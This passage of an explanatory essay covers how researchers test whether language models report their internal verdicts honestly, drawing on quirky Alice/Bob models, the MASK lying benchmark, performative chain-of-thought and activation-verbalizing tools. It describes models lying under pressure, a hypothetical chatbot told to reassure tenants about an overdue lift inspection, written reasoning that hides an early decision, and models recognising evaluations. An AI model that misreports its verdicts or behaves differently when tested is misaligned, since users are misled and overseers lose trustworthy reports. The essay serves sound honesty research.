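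The normalisation may partly explain the trouble with unbalanced data. If every proposed solution in the training set is correct, every "Yes" text is true, so subtracting the average "Yes" state removes the signal for truth along with the signal for the word. Combining several methods helped in some tests, but no method was reliable across all three challenges.

### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

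These tests add distractions to the prompt. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) instead fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 datasets. Each fine-tuned model answers correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and makes systematic errors when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

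Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's output coincide, and tested them on Bob's, where they differ. They report the share of the lost performance that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Logistic regression on pairs of answers recovered 89 percent of the gap between them. In the hardest test, probes trained on Alice's easy questions had an average AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard ones. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87, so the probes recovered about three-quarters of the gap.

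This result depends on the layer. Probes in middle layers usually matched the truth, while those in later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe performed close to the best of any layer on Alice's questions, a rule that needs no labels from Bob's prompts.

Varying the prompt templates revealed a large difference between methods. The table gives the share recovered in the hardest test for Mistral 7B. For the last column, every varied prompt ended with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?"

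| Probe | One template | Ten or more templates | Varied text, same final question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on single prompts | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression on pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| CCS | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| Main direction of difference between pairs | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

With mixed templates, the two unsupervised methods recovered almost nothing. The ceiling fell only from 0.95 to 0.93, so the model still had the information. Pairing the answers cancels the effect of the format only if the format stays the same. The methods may have failed because a "Yes" affects the hidden state differently in each template, and one average can't remove all of these effects.

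In several datasets, the prompt asks what Bob thinks, so the model's "wrong" answers for Bob correctly report his false beliefs. One dataset asks whether Bob thinks a city is in the Northern Hemisphere. The best probe recovered 92 percent of the gap on that dataset, which shows that a probe can still read the truth while the model outputs what someone else believes.

Even so, the experiment does not test for a human simulator. Alice and Bob disagree about some of the training questions, so a probe that tracked Bob's beliefs would make errors in training. A human simulator would make no such errors, because the person it simulates is right about every training question and wrong only later. Mallen and colleagues instead ruled out a probe that tracks the model's output.

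Recent follow-ups do not fill this gap. *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports higher accuracy than CCS on quirky models, but its method uses each question's correct answer to find its direction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, then asks it to behave as if the evaluator were ideal. But the model might take "ideal" to mean an evaluator who knows the truth, or merely one who is harder to fool.

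### Evidence that could separate the two reporters

Format tests can rule out a readout that tracks the output word, the layout or the usual meaning of "Yes". To rule out a human simulator, researchers need questions that people get wrong but whose correct answers can be learned another way. Less informed evaluators can stand in for the people, and experts or reliable records can supply the correct labels. Researchers should train the readout only on questions the evaluators get right. On the questions the evaluators get wrong, a direct translator would have an AUROC near 1, and a human simulator would have an AUROC near 0.

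Pairs like the two vault scenes would improve the test because the fact changes while everything the evaluator sees stays the same, so a readout of the evaluator's belief can't change between them. The answers have to change in the right direction, though, because a change alone proves little. The Alignment Research Center rejected proposals that simply reward varied answers, since a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness and pick any story that fits the video.

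It would also help to show that the model uses the information. Christiano and colleagues treat a feature of the computation as a strong sign of knowledge if it tracks the fact and thereby improves the model's predictions. In the vault example, editing the direction that supposedly means "the diamond is a fake" should change both the reporter's answer and the predictor's forecast of a jeweller's test result.

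A readout that passed all of these tests might still track the experts' beliefs. Christiano and colleagues make this point about better training data, where each improvement in the people who supply the labels rules out simulators of weaker evaluators but not a simulator of the best available one. They therefore looked beyond the answers for properties that would favour honesty, such as simplicity. Translating a few facts seems simpler than simulating a person, but this advantage could disappear if the predictor's concepts differ so much from human ones that translation becomes very complex.

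## What follows for judging whether a model reports honestly?

When a model's stated answer contradicts a good readout of its internal verdict, the cause is often something more ordinary than lying. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every conclusion in the logic task because of its threshold for saying YES, and nobody had given it a reason to mislead.

### Three reasons for the gap

Even if the readout tracks something the model uses, and not just something a probe can decode, the model's stated answer can differ from the readout for three reasons.

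- *Failure to express.* The model has a verdict, but the step that turns it into an answer goes wrong, for example because the model favours the letter A.
- *Misreporting.* The model has a verdict and can express it, but it states something else because the prompt gives it an incentive to.
- *No settled verdict.* The model's assessment changes with the wording or from one run to the next, so the readout captures a passing state.

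A model is dishonest only when it misreports its internal verdict. If the verdict is wrong and the model reports it accurately, the model is mistaken but honest, and its answer agrees with the readout.

Four tests help tell these cases apart: swapping the labels, negating the question, correcting the threshold and removing the incentive to mislead. Imagine a chatbot that speaks for a building's owner. Its prompt contains a service log showing that the last lift inspection was 14 months ago, a rule that inspections are due every 12 months, and an instruction to reassure tenants. A tenant asks, "Is the lift's inspection up to date? Answer A for yes or B for no." The chatbot answers A, but a readout indicates "overdue". The table shows what three invented chatbots would do in each test.

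| Prompt or correction | Failure to express | Misreporting | No settled verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | A (up to date) | A (up to date) | A (up to date) |
| Swap the labels: A for no, B for yes | A (overdue) | B (up to date) | A or B |
| Negate the question: "Is it overdue?" | A (overdue) | B (up to date) | A or B |
| Correct the threshold | B (overdue) | A (up to date) | A or B |
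| Remove the instruction to reassure | A (up to date) | B (overdue) | A or B |

The margins, here logit(A) minus logit(B), explain the pattern. The chatbot that fails to express its verdict has a preference of 2.0 for the letter A and a verdict that favours "overdue" by 0.8. Its margin is 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 on the original prompt and 2.0 + 0.8 = 2.8 after the swap or the negation, so it always outputs A. Subtracting the letter preference from the original margin leaves −0.8, which corresponds to B, "overdue". Removing the instruction to reassure has no effect on these results.

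With the instruction, the misreporting chatbot favours "up to date" by 3.0, whichever letter stands for it. It therefore gives the same false answer in every format, and there is no letter preference for a new threshold to correct. Without the instruction, it favours "overdue" by 3.0. The third chatbot's margin is only 0.1, so any small change can push it across zero. Its readout should vary too, while the other two chatbots' readouts should stay at "overdue".

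No single test is enough. A model that always swaps the answer letters would answer A, B and B to the first three prompts, like the misreporting chatbot, and correcting the threshold would not help. Only the last test would distinguish the two, because the letter-swapping model would still answer A without the instruction.

The threshold correction also has to be fitted on neutral prompts. An instruction to reassure might shift the margins on every question about safety, much as a single sentence about base rates did in Laubrock's experiment. A threshold fitted with that instruction would correct for the misreporting as well as any letter preference, and the model would appear merely miscalibrated. A readout that tracks what a person would believe, like the human simulator, could also pass all four tests.

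### How MASK separates belief from statement

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies the last of these tests, removing the incentive, to 1,500 examples. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. Each example concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent.

1. A *pressure prompt* puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some goal, for example when it drafts a press statement.
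2. Neutral prompts ask the model about the same fact three times. If the fact has a yes-or-no answer, two more prompts ask about related details.
3. An LLM judge reads each response and records which answer it commits to, if any.
4. A program compares the records. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answers.

The benchmark records "no belief" if the neutral answers are inconsistent, and an evasion if the response to the pressure prompt is vague. Neither counts as a lie. The comparison does not use the correct answer, so a model that repeats a sincere mistake under pressure counts as honest. Ren and colleagues also avoided pressure prompts that claim to offer new evidence, since those could change the model's belief as well as its statement.

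The team tested 30 models, all now superseded. Grok 2 lied on 63.0 percent of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6 percent. To check that these were lies, the team sent GPT-4o a follow-up message that took it out of its role and removed the pressure, then compared whether it admitted lying with the benchmark's labels. The two agreed in 83.6 percent of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. The team counted any reply that began "Answer: No" as an admission, so a general preference for "No" would also have produced admissions. Reversing the question in half of the follow-ups would have controlled for this.

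MASK's "no belief" category covers cases where a model has no settled verdict, and MASK compares answers to try to catch misreporting. It has no separate check for cases where a model fails to express its verdict. The answer format could affect its results.

- *The format changes along with the pressure.* A model may write a press statement under pressure and answer a short factual question without it. The difference between the two answers then combines the effect of the incentive with the effect of the task. Asking for the same press statement without the incentive would separate them.
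- *Repetition does not reveal a stable bias.* Three identical requests detect random variation. They don't detect a preference for a word or a position, which would produce the same answer each time, as it did in Perplexity Decider. The questions about related details are a better check, but only yes-or-no facts have them.
- *The judge can misread a response.* On 150 examples that the team labelled by hand, the final result agreed with the automatic one 86.4 percent of the time. If the judge finds a definite claim more easily in a short answer than in a press statement, some lies will count as evasions.
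- *Some examples have no neutral question.* MASK has six types of pressure prompt, and in one of them the system prompt supplies the facts. As *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes, that type has no prompts to elicit belief. The lift example would belong to it. Without a neutral question, a model that misread the service log could look like a liar.

The scoring also affects comparisons between models. Suppose two models each contradict half of their consistent beliefs, but one has consistent beliefs on 40 percent of the examples and the other on 90 percent. Their lie rates would be 20 and 45 percent. Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, which may partly explain the rank correlation of −0.60 they found between training compute and honesty.

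### Factual questions and questions about opinions

MASK leaves out matters of opinion because they have no correct answer to check. Surveys of models' politics and values consist almost entirely of opinion questions, and they often treat one response as the model's view. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, July 2026) compared how well opinions and checkable answers withstand changes to the prompt.

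They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The factual questions came from MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench, and the opinion questions from the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey. For each question and each type of change, they computed

consistency = versions that give the most common answer / all valid versions

A model that answers "agree" to nine of ten versions scores 0.9, whether or not anybody else agrees. The models decoded at temperature zero.

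| Change to the prompt | Factual | Opinion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout and separators | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Near synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |
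| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 | 0.062 |

Opinions were less stable under every type of change, but the difference was large only for order and layout. Rewording, which might alter what a survey question means, had little effect.

The figures for option order need some caution. A model that answered 80 percent of factual questions correctly in every order would have a consistency of at least 0.80, so 0.485 is very low. The models may have been weak; Kamal and colleagues name only the model families, not the versions or sizes. Or the comparison may have partly tracked option letters instead of content. The paper describes following the correct answer when the options move, but survey questions have no correct answer. If the team compared those answers by letter, a model that kept the same opinion would look inconsistent. Without the option-order results, the averages are 0.910 for facts and 0.863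 for opinions, so a smaller difference remains.

If a model "supports" a policy in one layout and "opposes" it in another, it may have no settled opinion, or the layout may interfere with how it expresses a stable one. The inconsistency alone doesn't show that the model is lying. Kamal and colleagues recommend reporting consistency across prompts with any survey score. But consistency doesn't establish that a model has an opinion, because a model that agrees with everything is also perfectly consistent when only the wording changes.

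### When the written reasoning lags behind the answer

Models that reason in writing give an auditor more text to check. In *Reasoning Theater* (March 2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues tested whether this text reveals when a model has settled on its answer. They gave DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. At successive points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways.

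- A *probe* used the hidden states up to that point. Ordinary linear probes on a single token did no better than chance, so the team used probes that learn which tokens to weight most.
- *Forced answering* cut the reasoning short and made the model choose a letter at once.
- A *reader*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the text so far. It named the answer that the model had committed to, or replied "N/A" if the text did not reveal one.

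On MMLU, where most questions require recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader was. On GPQA Diamond, which needs more steps of reasoning, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

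They call it *performative* reasoning when a model commits to an answer early and then keeps deliberating. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, even though the probe had assigned over 90 percent probability to its final answer since the end of the prompt. Much of this extra text added little accuracy. On MMLU, stopping as soon as the probe reached 95 percent confidence and taking the probe's answer saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy.

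Forced answering makes the probe's result more convincing. The team trained the probes on MMLU, so their weak early performance on GPQA Diamond could have been because they transferred poorly, but forced answering needs no training and followed the same pattern. It also shows that the model could produce the answer early, which a probe can't establish. The probe still has an early advantage over the reader, because it always had to guess while the reader could abstain. The probe also predicts only a letter from A to D, so it can't show by itself whether the model has settled on an option's content, its position or its letter. Shuffling the letters would test this.

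None of the three gaps applies to the final answer here, because it agrees with the early readout. The text before the answer is misleading because it suggests that the model is still undecided. Boppana and colleagues offer an explanation that involves no intent to deceive: training mainly rewards the outcome, so an answer given after needless text earns as much reward as one given immediately.

Some of the hesitation a model expresses reflects real uncertainty. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations made up 2.0 percent of steps in responses where the probe stayed above 90 percent throughout, and 4.5 percent in the others. The paper's summary says these moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief, but a ratio of about two to one doesn't support a claim that strong. The team also found that neither the shift in the probe nor the sentence expressing it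 consistently came first.

When an auditor compares a probe's readout with a model's answer, it matters when the readout was taken. On a question about printing a value in Python 3, the probe's prediction reached 90 percent for an answer that fits Python 2. At step 38 the model's reasoning turned to the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. The earlier readout would have contradicted the final answer only because the model had corrected itself in between.

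### Tools that put activations into words

A model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to its internal verdict. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to read activations directly. A probe returns only a number for a question chosen in advance, but several newer tools return text. *LatentQA*, for instance, trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations.

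*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses two modified copies of the model under study and does not involve questions.

1. The *verbalizer* receives the activation from one token and writes a description of it.
2. The *reconstructor* reads the description, without seeing the activation, and tries to rebuild it.
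3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction.

Nobody can look up what an activation really encodes, so Anthropic uses the quality of the reconstruction as a substitute for the truth of the description. The measure is

variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the activations)

The fraction of variation in the activations that the reconstructor explains is 0 if it always returns the average activation and 1 if it makes no errors. The trained tools reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20 to 40 percent of the variation is unexplained. The unexplained part could include a verdict that depends on a few directions.

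The descriptions also contain invented details. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, the description may name a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. They also have causal evidence that the descriptions reflect something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description at the line break mentioned that rhyme. The team changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. The new ending followed the edit about half the time.

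The team used the tool to check whether Claude recognized evaluations without saying so. Its descriptions mentioned testing more often on evaluation transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after the team rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic. Differences in layout could explain the first result, as they did for Devbunova's probe. The drop after the rewriting is better evidence, although the rewriting may also have removed the features that make a prompt look like a benchmark.

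A description needs the same four tests as any other readout. The reconstruction reward favours whatever helps to rebuild the activation, and near the end of a prompt that may be the upcoming word more than the verdict. The verbalizer's training also affects how it writes. It is first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, and their short paragraphs with topic headings persist throughout training. In the lift example, the tests would work as follows.

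- After a swap of the labels or a negated question, the descriptions should still mention an overdue inspection, even if the letter they predict changes.
- If the descriptions mention concealment, an auditor should compare how often they do so on neutral prompts. A verbalizer that often writes about concealment has a threshold problem in prose.
- Without the instruction to reassure tenants, mentions of concealment should become rare while mentions of the overdue inspection remain.

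The verbalizer samples its text at random, so each test needs several descriptions of the same activation. A tool that takes questions, such as *LatentQA*, also needs a check on whether the wording of the auditor's question influences the reply.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, a related technique that returns single words identifying the concepts a model is ready to verbalize at a given point. Format tests are especially relevant here because a model about to answer "Yes" is ready to output that word whatever it means under the instruction. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy sources and filters out spurious words. It recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but this doesn't show that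 it gives the same verdict under different instructions.

The AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new and their limits poorly understood. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, but they treated the tool's descriptions as a source of hypotheses and checked their conclusions with other methods, such as steering the model or inspecting its training data.
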